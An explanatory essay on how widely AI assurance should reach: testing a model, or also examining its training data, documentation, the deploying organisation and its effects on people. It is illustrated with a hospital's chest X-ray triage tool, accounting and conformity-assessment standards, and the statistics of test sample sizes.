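# The scope of AI assurance: model testing and certification, or data, documentation and organisations too

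## What is AI assurance, and what is in dispute about its scope?

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the organisation that makes it, meets stated criteria. It serves people, such as buyers, regulators and patients, who did not build the system and cannot easily inspect it. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) says that assurance originated in accountancy and spread to cyber security and quality management. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (2025), a survey by the US research non-profit MITRE, instead derives the term from software assurance and quality assurance. Current practice draws on both accountants' checks of statements that one party makes to another and software engineers' checks of products against their specifications.

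The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government advisory body, argued in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) that buyers need help with two problems. The information problem is finding out whether a system deserves trust. The communication problem is getting the findings to the people who need them, in a form they can use. If either problem goes unsolved, people trust systems that do not deserve it or refuse systems that do. In practice, buyers often rely on the seller's word. Resaro, a company that sells AI assurance, wrote *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* partly for adopters who would otherwise have to rely on vendors' unverified claims.

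People agree on that much, but they disagree about how much an assessor has to examine. An assessor can test the AI model, which is the component that a developer trains on data, or the AI system, which is the model together with its prompts, filters, tools and interface. The dispute is over whether AI assurance should also include examining the training data, the developer's paperwork, the organisation that runs the system and the effects on people.

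### A hospital buys an X-ray tool

Suppose a hospital is considering buying a tool that ranks chest X-rays by urgency, so that radiologists read the most worrying ones first. US regulators already have a device class for such tools, which the FDA's *Product Classification* describes as software that identifies or prioritises time-sensitive images for clinical users to review. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, an interview study, describes a tool that marks the suspicious region on each X-ray, labels the findings and moves abnormal cases up the queue.

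Before signing, the hospital might want assurance of five claims:

1. The tool is accurate. It flags a stated share of the abnormal X-rays (its sensitivity) and leaves alone a stated share of the normal ones (its specificity).
2. It performs acceptably in each subgroup of patients, for instance in older people as well as younger ones.
3. The vendor obtained the training data lawfully.
4. The vendor's documents are accurate, and describe the version the hospital is buying.
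5. Staff can use the tool safely on the ward, with this hospital's workload and this hospital's queue.

A tool can satisfy some of these while others remain unresolved. A healthcare organisation in Singapore hired Resaro to test a commercial chest X-ray tool on images from local facilities and compare it with experienced radiologists. Resaro's *Evaluating the Performance & Robustness of an AI System* reports strong robustness overall and no sign of bias between men and women. It also reports differences between age groups, which Resaro could not explain without further analysis. The evaluation did not address how the vendor obtained its training images.

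An accurate tool can still make little difference to patients. LungIMPACT, a randomised trial in five English hospital trusts, covered 93,326 chest X-rays and used an AI tool that earlier tests had found highly sensitive and specific. According to UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, AI ranking cut the median wait for a radiologist's report from 47 hours to 34. The median time from X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the ranking and 46 without, a difference that was not statistically significant, because the appointments and scans that follow a report came no sooner. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, concluded that hospitals should not use AI to reorder the queue for X-rays requested by UK primary care. The trial shows that a tool's accuracy is a poor guide to what it will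 change, though it measured speed of diagnosis and so does not settle whether such a tool is safe on a ward. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals*, a consultation draft, asks departments to record how their pathway performs before they install anything, so that they can compare its performance afterwards.

### The parts of an assurance engagement

Accountants have set out most carefully what an assurance exercise must contain. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote ISAE 3000 for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, and national bodies have adopted it, including the Malaysian Institute of Accountants in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022). Under the standard, a practitioner gathers evidence to express a conclusion that is meant to make intended users more confident about how something measures up against criteria.

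Assurance usually involves three parties, according to *Three party relationship* by ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute. The responsible party answers for what is being examined, the practitioner examines it, and the users rely on the result. When the hospital asks about accuracy, the vendor is the responsible party and the hospital is the user. When the question is about safe use on the ward, the hospital is the responsible party and its patients or regulator are the users.

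The object of assurance is the thing a claim is about, which ISAE 3000 calls the underlying subject matter. Criteria are the benchmarks for judging it. They must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the users. A claim such as "the tool is good" needs a criterion, such as flagging at least 95 per cent of the X-rays that two radiologists judge urgent. Evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality.

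The practitioner gives the conclusion in a written report, with either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then gives a direct opinion. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and states only whether they found anything to suggest a material error. The standard does not count consulting as assurance. The UK government makes a similar distinction for AI when it writes that without standards "we have advice, not assurance".

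All this determines the form of an assurance engagement but leaves its scope nearly open. According to the CDEI's summary of the accounting rules, an appropriate subject matter only has to be identifiable and possible to evaluate consistently against the criteria. A model, a dataset and a hospital's training programme for radiologists can all meet that condition, so the accounting rules cannot settle the dispute over the scope of AI assurance.

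### Testing, inspection, audit, certification and accreditation

Product regulation has its own vocabulary, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC define in ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020). Conformity assessment means demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements. Testing means determining one or more characteristics of the object by a set procedure, such as running the tool on several thousand X-rays and counting the misses. Inspection means examining the object and determining whether it conforms, using professional judgement where the requirements are general. An engineer who checks the hospital's installation against the vendor's instructions is inspecting it. Auditing means obtaining relevant information and evaluating objectively how far the object fulfils requirements fixed beforehand. An audit can cover a product, but also a process or a management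 system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its work.

Someone still has to review the results of these activities, decide that they demonstrate conformity, and issue a statement saying so. ISO/IEC calls this a declaration if the maker issues the statement, and certification if an independent third party does. The statement covers only the objects and characteristics within its stated scope, and is not by itself a legal guarantee. Accreditation is formal confirmation that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. The British accreditation body UKAS, for example, has been developing accreditation for firms that certify companies' AI management systems.

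People who work on AI use these words more loosely. In *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), the CDEI noted that "audit" could mean either a check against a fixed standard or an open-ended inquiry into risk. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues reserve "audit" for examining outcomes and use "assurance" for examining both outcomes and the process behind them, though they acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for both. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, uses "assurance" only for evaluations before deployment or a material change. Some apparent disagreements about scope are only about what these words mean.

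### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC also sorts checks by who carries them out. A first-party check is done by the organisation that provides the object, as when the vendor tests its own tool. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in the object, such as the hospital, or a regulator acting for consumers. A third-party check is done by an assessor who is independent of the provider and has no user interest. If a client controls an outside firm's work, the check falls in the client's category, so a consultant under the vendor's control performs a first-party check. The Singapore evaluation was therefore a second-party check if the healthcare organisation controlled it, even though Resaro neither made the tool nor meant to use it.

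The CDEI argues that first- and second-party assurance is often insufficient because business interests leave outsiders unable to tell whether the result faithfully reflects the system. This argument is strong when vendors test their own products. It is weaker when a hospital tests a system before buying it, because the hospital benefits from finding faults early. It becomes stronger again once the hospital has paid and needs to convince patients. In its blog on types of assurance, the CDEI said independence is essential for checks against a standard but not strictly necessary for exploring risks. The public also appears to care about independence. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) states that people care as much about who provides the assurance as about the process.

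### Three readings of the scope

On the narrow reading, AI assurance consists of testing a model and certifying the result. Resaro's *What Can You Actually Assure in AI?* says this is what people typically picture. There is a good argument for this reading: the tool affects a patient through the ranking it produces, so for a given ranking, the state of the vendor's files makes no difference to the patient. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) comes close to this position, although the certification scheme it draws on, from the testing company TÜV AUSTRIA, also covers the development process. The paper treats three steps as central to any assessment: define the range of cases the system will meet, set minimum performance according to risk, and test the finished model on independent random samples. Of the hospital's five claims, the narrow reading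 covers accuracy and subgroup performance.

The extended reading adds the training data and the documentation. A hospital can test only on the X-rays it has, but knowing how the vendor built the tool may show where it will fail on others. Claims that the data is lawful and the documents are accurate also need checking, and test scores cannot verify them. The UK government accepts that assessors may need access to training data, models and information on how a company manages its systems. It says assurance firms name the lack of such access as a barrier to their work. Companies withhold access partly to protect commercial secrets, so the extended reading requires more from vendors as well as from assessors.

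The wide reading adds the organisation, the deployment and the effects on people, and so includes safe use on the ward. The UK government's 2024 guide takes this reading, placing training data, models, systems and the "broader operational context" within scope, including the impact on groups and individuals. Stanford's *Mind the Gap* likewise includes organisations and professionals among the things assurance evaluates for quality. Resaro argues that a sound model can still do harm in a hospital that gives nobody the authority to override it, and that a well-run hospital can still install a tool built on flawed data. It concludes that none of these examinations is optional. Resaro sells assurance, so a wider scope means a larger market for it. Its premise is still sound, and LungIMPACT supports it in a different way. Its conclusion is easier to dispute, because a defender of the narrow reading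 can agree that someone must check safety on the ward but reply that hospitals already have clinical governance for this, and that calling it AI assurance adds nothing.

### Object or evidence

Part of the dispute arises because "in scope" has two meanings. Data and documents can be in scope as the subject of a claim, or as evidence for a claim about something else. "The vendor obtained the X-rays lawfully" is a claim about the data. To judge it, an assessor reads consents, contracts and licences. The tool's performance is irrelevant, since a tool trained on stolen records might still rank X-rays perfectly. "The tool works on older patients" is a claim about the tool. An assessor who finds hardly anyone over 75 in the training set has reason to doubt this claim, but can test it more directly by running the tool on older patients' X-rays.

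Someone can therefore accept one use of the data and reject the other. A statistician may think that only tests show how a tool performs, but still want the lawfulness of the data checked because the hospital could also face legal trouble. An engineer may search the training set for weak spots worth testing, but regard lawfulness as a job for lawyers. Both would say that assurance includes the data, but they would mean different things by it.

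Documents can also be both objects of assurance and evidence for it. Resaro's *The Full Inventory* lists a system's technical documentation as an object of assurance and model cards (short summaries of a model's purpose, tests and limits) as evidence. A model card is normally part of the technical documentation, so an assessor may both check whether the card is accurate and rely on it as evidence.

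Treating data as an object of assurance is justified if someone relies on a claim about them. Using data as evidence about the model also requires showing that they are linked to the model's behaviour strongly enough to support the conclusion. Assessors often assume such links. Kim and colleagues examine both how an organisation builds a system and what the system produces, and they say openly that they do not try to establish that better process causes better outcomes. They rely on the widely accepted premise that process shapes behaviour, and treat both the process and the system's outputs as incomplete signals of quality.

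Accountants, who have more practice at assurance, reason in a similar way. Under the text adopted by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, a practitioner giving reasonable assurance must test the controls behind the reported information whenever other procedures alone cannot supply enough evidence. The controls then serve as evidence for a conclusion that is still about the reported information. The case for the extended reading depends heavily on whether training data and development records can support conclusions about a model as well as controls support conclusions about a company's figures, which is an empirical question.

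## Where do published definitions draw the boundary?

Most published definitions of AI assurance cover much more than model testing. They use similar words but differ on what an assessor examines for its own sake, what serves only as evidence about the system, and whether auditing is a separate activity. Some technical guidance has a narrower scope and explains why.

### The UK definitions

In 2021 the CDEI wrote that people may want assurance about "a system or process, documentation, a product or an organisation". In 2024 the UK government defined assurance in general as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about any item on that list. It added that AI assurance does this for "the trustworthiness of AI systems". Its September 2025 roadmap introduced AI assurance using only the wording about AI systems.

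Under the general wording, a check of the X-ray vendor's documents or management is assurance in its own right, while under the wording about AI it counts only if it shows something about the trustworthiness of the tool. The CDEI included in trustworthiness how organisations govern and manage a system and whether it complies with standards and regulations, so this condition narrows the scope much less than it would if trustworthiness meant only good performance. In 2025 the government likewise tied assurance to developing and deploying AI responsibly and lawfully. Although the UK definition never mentions data, it therefore covers, as a matter of compliance, the hospital's question about whether the vendor obtained its training X-rays lawfully.

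The CDEI also listed nine assurance techniques, which show the intended breadth better than the definition does. It arranged them by how precisely an assessor can measure the subject. Formal verification, at the precise end, uses mathematics to establish that a system meets a requirement. It works only for requirements that can be stated exactly, and the CDEI noted that it cannot guarantee that a system's outputs are fair. Impact assessment, at the uncertain end, tries to anticipate effects on such things as equality and human rights. The list also includes performance testing, bias audits of a system's outputs or input data, and compliance audits, which can cover an organisation's processes. Certification can apply to an organisation or a person as well as to a product or service.

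Effects on people are in scope, but nobody can observe harms that have not yet happened, so the CDEI wrote that assurance can apply to the process of assessing impact and to the measures an organisation takes against possible harms. Its example of an impact assessment is a mandatory questionnaire for Canadian government departments, with 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation. A hospital that asks about effects before installing the X-ray tool can learn whether someone has thought about them competently, but to find out what the effects are, it has to measure them afterwards, as the LungIMPACT trial did.

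The UK government's 2025 roadmap takes a broad view of assurance but excludes the certification of AI products, which is central to the narrow reading. The work concerns the quality of the people and firms that provide assurance, and the government said only that its approach would complement product certification if a scheme emerged. As an example of an existing service, it cited the British Standards Institution's auditing and dataset testing, which assesses algorithms, models and datasets to verify that a system performs as intended. This service examines more than a model's outputs, but its conclusion is still about performance.

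### Assurance and audit

The US Department of Transportation's 2024 definition, which Kim and colleagues adopt, covers evaluating and assuring "expected properties of AI components or AI-enabled systems" throughout their lifecycle. A model is clearly a component, and a dataset might be one. The definition does not mention documents, organisations or effects on people.

Kim and colleagues nonetheless have their assessor examine much more than components and systems. The assessor starts by asking whether using AI would improve on current practice, when there may not yet be a system to evaluate. The assessor then follows the work through problem formulation, data, modelling, testing, deployment and monitoring, and interviews people ranging from executives to affected communities. Only the word "lifecycle" in the definition covers all this, so two assessors could accept the same definition and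 carry out very different examinations.

Kim and colleagues distinguish assurance from auditing in three ways. They confine auditors to outcomes. They also say that auditors work mainly after deployment, while assurance practitioners work throughout the lifecycle. Finally, auditors look for faults and rule breaches, often with penalties in view, while assurance practitioners help the organisation improve.

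On this view, an audit is one major element of assurance. "Outcomes" in this framework include the data, models and experimental results that development produces. Inspecting the training set therefore counts as examining an outcome, while asking how the team chose it counts as examining a process.

The division between outcomes and process rests on an analogy with business accounting. Kim and colleagues write that accountants audit a company's statements, whereas assurance examines how the company produced its records. ISAE 3000 does not support this distinction, because under it tests of controls support a conclusion about reported information. ISO/IEC's definition of auditing does not support it either, because it includes processes. Audits and assurance only tend to differ in timing, since a hospital can commission an audit before it buys anything.

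The framework's constructive purpose makes it harder for assessors to be independent. They recommend improvements and can check at the next engagement whether the organisation has made them. Assessors who judge the results of their own advice have a reason to find that it worked. Kim and colleagues want third-party assessors in order to reduce conflicts of interest, and the constructive role works against that aim. They openly present the distinction as a choice of emphasis.

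Kim and colleagues also use a division by the auditing researcher Jakob Mökander, which is more helpful for settling scope because it depends only on what the auditor examines. Technology-oriented audits, the narrow kind, examine an AI system's properties and capabilities, while process audits, the broad kind, examine the provider's governance and quality management. An auditor who runs the X-ray tool on several thousand images and compares how often it misses disease in men and women is doing a technology-oriented audit, and doesn't need the vendor's help once the hospital has a copy. An auditor who asks how the vendor decides that a new version is ready for release is doing a process audit, and needs to see the vendor's files. The first auditor may find that the tool misses more disease in women, and the second may find out how the vendor came to release it in that state.

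Mökander found plenty of research on both kinds of audit but little exchange between them, and argued that an effective audit has to link the two. Kim and colleagues call only the technology-oriented examination an audit, and use "assurance" for the two together. The CDEI would class a check of the vendor's release procedure as a compliance audit. The UK government describes auditing as one specialism within a wider assurance profession and doesn't confine it to outcomes. All of them would let an assessor examine the release procedure, whatever they call that examination.

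Training data can fall on either side of Mökander's division. An auditor can count how many X-rays in a dataset came from women over 75. The auditor can also ask which hospitals supplied the images and which patients they left out, but those questions are about how the vendor worked. A definition that includes "data" without elaborating leaves unclear whether it covers both kinds of check.

### Technical guidance that leaves out data collection

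Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) wrote *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* for the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, as guidance for people who design and develop machine-learning models. The report covers the dataset but deliberately excludes data collection and its design because, they explain, it concerns model development. Developers at that stage generally have a dataset already and must decide what to do with it. The report therefore aims to find and reduce deficiencies in the data rather than to reject data that fall below an acceptable standard.

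The data still matter despite the exclusion. Adel and colleagues argue that testers must examine the data as well as the software, because a machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data rather than from hand-written rules. They recommend checking that values have the right format and lie in the expected range, looking for missing or duplicate records, measuring how well the data represent different groups, and checking whether there are enough examples for the task. These checks go beyond running a finished model and recording its answers.

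One of their examples is a tool that sorts brain scans into healthy, Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment. People seldom have a brain scan without a reason, so the dataset may contain far fewer healthy people than patients. A developer can correct the proportions, for instance by using the scans of healthy people more often in training, but the few healthy people in the dataset may still not resemble healthy people in general. Some of them presumably had scans because of symptoms that turned out to be harmless. Only someone who knows how the hospital collected the scans can tell whether the healthy group is representative.

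The report's appendix gives an example of the same limit. Adel and colleagues took a bank's customer records, in which women made up 56 per cent of the customers who left and 43 per cent of those who stayed. They trained a generative model on these records and used it to produce synthetic customers, for whom the shares were 57 and 44 per cent. They concluded that developers could not straightforwardly fix the imbalance, and that investigating it further would require more real data, possibly from other banks or periods, or a dedicated analysis of the causes. The synthetic customers could not show whether the pattern held beyond this dataset because, as the report notes, a generative model reproduces only the structure it found in the original data. Finding out would have required collecting more data.

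Leaving out data collection is sensible in a manual for developers who cannot change how someone else gathered the data. It is a poor model for a hospital's purchasing checks, because the hospital can still refuse the product. The report also gives little support to the narrow reading, since it calls for testers to examine the training data even when the finished model is available.

### Resaro's three layers

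Resaro draws a much wider boundary. Its map of what assessors can examine has three layers, and in a second article Resaro lists thirteen objects across them:

1. The management system of the organisation that deploys the AI: its governance, its monitoring and maintenance, its arrangements for assurance, and the competence of the people who carry out assurance.
2. The technical solution: the model and algorithm, the system as a whole, the data, the computing infrastructure, the technical documentation, and the solution as installed in its particular setting.
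3. The impact: the real-world effects, the competence of operators and the human oversight they provide, and the arrangements for consultation, complaints and redress.

For each object, the map gives the properties that matter, such as completeness or independence, and the material an assessor needs to judge them. Resaro wants assessors to check that a document or procedure exists, but also whether it is good enough and whether people keep it up to date and use it. At the hospital, an assessor would first check for a policy that lets radiologists override the X-ray tool, then look at records of overrides and at whether the workload leaves radiologists time to disagree with the ranking.

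The map shows how easily a claim can go unexamined. For example, a test of the X-ray tool's accuracy covers part of the second layer but does not check whether patients can complain. The map's own coverage is also uneven. Its first layer concerns the organisation that deploys the system, so it covers the vendor's management mainly through the hospital's checks on its suppliers. The questions that Resaro suggests for datasets cover representativeness, biases and limitations, but not whether the developer had the right to use the data.

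This list is one firm's position, and it does not show that every buyer needs all thirteen objects examined. Resaro's own evaluation in Singapore left out most of them, but could still be useful to the healthcare organisation that commissioned it.

### The definitions side by side

The table shows what each definition or guide covers. "Evidence" means the source mentions the item only as information an assessor may need to judge the system.

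| Source | Model | System | Data | Documents | Organisation | Effects on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDEI, 2021 | Implied | Yes | In bias audits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK government, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK government, 2025 | Evidence | Yes | Evidence | Not mentioned | Evidence | Not mentioned |
| US Department of Transportation, 2024 | Yes, as a component | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
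| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, through interviews and monitoring |
| Adel and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Partly | Yes, except collection | No | No | Only as bias in the model's decisions |
| Resaro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these sources draws the boundary where the extended reading does, including data and documents but excluding the organisation. Adel and colleagues include data but not the vendor's documents, and the sources that include documents also include the organisation. One likely reason is that documents describe what people did, so an assessor checking the vendor's account of its testing soon has to ask who ran the tests and who approved the results. The extended reading may still be a sensible limit for a particular engagement, but it needs a separate justification because these definitions do not provide one.

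### Does so wide a definition tell a buyer anything?

A sceptic can object that if assurance may concern a model, a filing system or a complaints procedure, a buyer learns nothing from hearing that a product has it. The UK market partly supports this objection. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a study by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, estimated that 524 firms supply AI assurance there. It sorted their products into two main groups. One consists of consulting, advice, training and help with procedures, and the other of technical tools for assessing AI systems. A vendor that tells the hospital it has paid for AI assurance could mean that a consultant advised the vendor's managers or that a laboratory measured the tool's sensitivity. Under the accountants' rules, the consultant's advice would not count as assurance.

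The sceptic can add that vendors could use more exact words. DSIT found that 94 per cent of UK industry was familiar with performance testing, 94 per cent with compliance audits and 37 per cent with model cards. If buyers already know what a performance test is, the vendor could say that it had commissioned one. Unlike the wide definition, reserving "assurance" for tested models would at least guarantee that somebody had run the model and measured the results.

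That guarantee would be useful but small. The hospital would still not know which version the laboratory tested, on whose X-rays, or what score counted as a pass. So even under the narrow definition, the hospital would need a statement of scope. Once a report contains one, the breadth of the word "assurance" does much less harm, because the reader can see what the assessor did and did not examine.

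Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, offers a way to describe scope. Bogen argues that people use words such as "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably and lose sight of what they want an assessment to achieve. The proposed remedy is to place each assessment on two scales. The first is the breadth of the question, in four steps:

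- Exploratory assessments look for any harm, including harms nobody has foreseen. Examples are open-ended attempts to provoke bad behaviour from a system and interviews with people it may affect.
- Structured assessments work through a known list of harms, as a human rights impact assessment does.
- Focused assessments examine one harm or procedural requirement in depth, such as a system's effect on elections.
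- Specific assessments apply a defined measure or requirement, such as a ratio between the selection rates of two groups.

Buyers can compare the results of a specific assessment and regulators can act on them, but the assessment misses anything its measure doesn't cover. An exploratory assessment can find things nobody expected, but it is harder to judge whether the assessors were thorough enough, and an organisation that assesses itself can avoid awkward subjects.

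The second scale is independence, which for Bogen depends on who chooses the systems and questions and who controls the publication of findings. Two outside audits of hiring software show why "external" is too broad a label. The auditing company ORCAA examined HireVue's video-interview assessments. HireVue required readers to accept a legal agreement before they could see the report, which did not disclose how much HireVue had influenced the presentation of the findings. Academic researchers who audited a pymetrics system published their contract, protocol and budget. Their university received the money before they delivered the results, and the contract stopped pymetrics from editing the findings except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still criticised the arrangement for apparent conflicts of interest, but readers had enough detail to judge that criticism.

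Bogen asks assessors to disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined, and to fix the acceptable results for specific tests in advance. This answers much of the objection, but to keep the scheme simple, Bogen deliberately sets aside whether assessors look at technical artefacts or organisational processes, which is the question that divides the three readings of AI assurance. The scheme classes an assessment as broad or specific by how open-ended its question is, not by what it examines. An open-ended search for bad behaviour can therefore concern a model alone, while checking one claim that a company makes about its data practices is a specific assessment of something outside the model.

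A useful statement of scope therefore also has to name the object. Adel and colleagues make a similar recommendation, asking that reports begin with the purpose of the system and of the evaluation, and define the scope and the functions being evaluated. For the X-ray tool, the statement might read: "We tested version 3.2 on 4,000 X-rays from two hospitals, against a sensitivity of 95 per cent agreed beforehand. We did not examine the training data, the vendor's documents or use on the ward. The hospital paid us and cannot change our findings." A radiologist or a purchasing officer could act on that without first deciding what "assurance" means.

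The objection still applies to a different claim, that AI assurance must always cover everything on a list like Resaro's. If that were true, Resaro's evaluation in Singapore would not count as assurance, and few hospitals could afford any. The wide definition is easier to defend as a description of a field, with each engagement stating which part it covers. But the wide definition is still a problem for people who never read that statement. In DSIT's focus groups, members of the public judged technology by familiar brands, word of mouth, and certification or quality marks. An "accuracy tested" mark would be safer for them than an "assured" mark.

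## What can testing establish without looking at data or documents?

An "accuracy tested" mark is useful only if a test on some X-rays supports a conclusion about untested ones. Defenders of the narrow reading argue that a good test supports such a conclusion and that the vendor's files cannot. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) presents the technical part of their case. It criticises the draft EU AI Act for demanding extensive documentation without setting any level of quality that a test could check.

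In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules and can sometimes prove that they are correct. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model fits its data, and small changes in the settings or starting values can produce a very different model. Nobody can calculate the result in advance. A vendor can therefore follow good practice throughout and still produce a model that handles several similar X-rays correctly and fails on the next one. Nessler and colleagues conclude that any claim about what a model does must be statistical, like a claim that a drug works, and must come from trials on random samples.

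They also reject the idea that a representative training set makes a model fair. Training examples don't all have equal influence, and some methods deliberately give certain examples more weight. Developers may get better results from an unrepresentative set. If the X-ray tool kept missing disease in very old patients, the vendor might fix it by adding far more of their X-rays than any hospital would see, and a rule requiring representative data could forbid the fix. This is a strong argument against accepting a balanced dataset as proof of fairness, but the data may still help an assessor work out where a model is likely to fail.

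Nessler and colleagues regard human oversight, logging and defences against attack as important but secondary to the measured quality of the model, and they exempt laws on data access and transparency from their criticism.

### Functional trustworthiness, step by step

They call what such a test measures "functional trustworthiness". *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from TÜV AUSTRIA and its research partners, turns the idea into a procedure for auditors. TÜV AUSTRIA has a commercial interest in the procedure because it sells the resulting certificate, but anyone can check the paper's reasoning.

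The developer first defines the application domain, the range of cases the system is for. The definition describes how cases arise, what technical conditions the inputs must meet, and how someone else could draw a random sample. For the X-ray tool, it would specify the hospitals, the types of patient, the machines, the image resolution, and how radiographers position patients. It might then describe a random draw from all adult chest X-rays taken at those hospitals over six months. Because the definition is in words, two readers may understand it slightly differently. The white paper settles such differences by using the meaning an average informed user would give the definition, an approach it compares to product liability law.

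The sampling rule can change what a score means. Schweighofer and colleagues imagine a system that looks for scratches on metal parts, of which 80 per cent are blue and 20 per cent red. In a simple random sample, the system could score 80 per cent by getting every blue part right and every red part wrong. If the tester draws equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80 per cent means the system got at least 60 per cent of the red parts right. Either rule is valid, but a buyer can't interpret the score without knowing which one the tester used.

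The developer then derives minimum performance requirements from an analysis of the risks. For a trained model, the analyst decides what likelihood of failure is acceptable and the model has to meet that target, whereas in conventional engineering the analyst usually takes the likelihood as given. The hospital might require the tool to flag 95 per cent of urgent X-rays, both overall and in each age group.

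The tester then draws cases independently of the training process. No information about these cases may reach the model, whether through the training data or through engineers who have seen the test. For this reason, Nessler and colleagues oppose fixed test sets for certification. Once a commercially important test set exists, nobody can rule out that some of it has influenced training.

Finally, the tester asks whether the result could be luck. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that must be at least 90 per cent accurate and scores 94 per cent. On 100 cases, a system that was only 90 per cent accurate would score at least 94 per cent about 12 per cent of the time, so the result fails the usual 5 per cent standard. On 200 cases, this would happen about 3 per cent of the time, so the result passes.

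Testing many requirements also raises the risk of passing one wrongly. If a tool narrowly fails 20 requirements, and each independent test has a 5 per cent chance of passing it wrongly, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 64 per cent. A standard correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, but then each test needs more cases to be conclusive.

### How much 3,000 X-rays can show

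Suppose the hospital draws 3,000 X-rays at random from those that its radiologists judged urgent, and the tool flags every one. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

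The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 3,000 cases the bound is 0.1 per cent, or one urgent X-ray in a thousand. A tool with a higher miss rate would have missed at least one X-ray in more than 95 per cent of such tests. A single miss would have raised the bound to about 0.16 per cent.

| Cases tested with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
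| 50 | 5.8% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

This is a strong result, and the hospital can obtain it without seeing any training images or documents. But it applies to urgent X-rays as a whole. If only 60 of the 3,000 came from patients over 90, the upper bound on the miss rate for that group is about 5 per cent. A tool that missed 5 per cent of their X-rays and no others would have an overall miss rate of just 0.1 per cent, which is consistent with the overall bound.

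Whether 60 cases are enough depends on the requirement. They are just enough to show that the tool flags at least 95 per cent of urgent X-rays in patients over 90. To show that it misses no more than 0.1 per cent, the hospital would need 3,000 urgent X-rays from this group. Because these make up 2 per cent of the total, it would have to draw about 150,000 cases. It could instead sample more heavily from the group and adjust the overall figure, which Nessler and colleagues allow if the tester justifies the mathematics. But the tester would have to know beforehand which groups need extra cases.

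The calculation also assumes that the radiologists' judgements are correct and that the cases are independent. Three X-rays each from 1,000 patients give the hospital less evidence than one each from 3,000, because a tool that misreads one image of a patient is more likely to misread another of the same patient.

### A different population

The bound holds only for the population the hospital sampled. Schweighofer and colleagues list common mistakes from their audits, including training and testing a system on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland when the developer means to sell it across Europe. Some developers also imitate certain operating conditions by applying filters to ordinary images, so neither the training data nor the test data include the real conditions. For the X-ray tool, a new machine or a different mix of illnesses could raise the miss rate, and the earlier 3,000 cases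 would give no upper bound on the increase.

Nessler and colleagues call such gaps an unsolved problem for certification. They accept that testers may also need cases from outside the defined domain, but say valid measures for these are often difficult and sometimes impossible to design. The white paper calls for methods that detect unfamiliar inputs, and for monitoring once the system is in use to detect changes in the inputs and in how they relate to the right answers.

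A defender of the narrow reading can reply that an out-of-date test can be replaced with a new one. Retesting works well for a hospital that tries the tool on its own X-rays before buying. After that, it works only if someone notices that the patients or machines have changed, and passing the earlier test doesn't ensure that anyone will.

### Test cases the model has already seen

Contamination, where training examples also appear in the test, is harder to detect without seeing the training data. Adel and colleagues warn that a deep model trained on too little data may memorise its examples rather than learn anything general. If the test includes some of those examples, the score partly measures memorisation.

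Schweighofer and colleagues describe researchers who trained a model to detect pneumonia on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The researchers assigned 80 per cent of the images at random to training and the rest to validation, so some patients had images in both sets. The model learned features of individual patients and used them to predict the answers. When the researchers later kept all of each patient's images in the same set, performance fell. Nobody could have found the mistake from the original score without knowing how the researchers had divided the data.

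The white paper makes statistical testing the core of its method, but it also examines data gathering and development, partly because of contamination. Schweighofer and colleagues write that auditors must rule out such leakage for the performance evaluation to be valid. They have seen developers normalise a whole dataset before splitting it, which lets information about the test cases into training, and put frames from the same video in both the training and test sets. In these cases, an auditor looks at the data to check whether the test result is valid.

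The white paper also gives reasons that do not depend on the test. A system with an acceptable score can still have faults, and the auditors have met developers who ignored a systematic weakness in unusual cases because overall performance looked sufficient. Their catalogue also covers software security, data protection and ethics, because an accurate system can still be insecure or unlawful.

*AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes a Swiss certification scheme that also combines technical tests with requirements for processes and documents. Applicants must define performance metrics and justify their choice. Running the model cannot show that the hospital was right to measure missed disease rather than, say, average accuracy. Nessler and colleagues want that choice to come from a documented analysis of risk.

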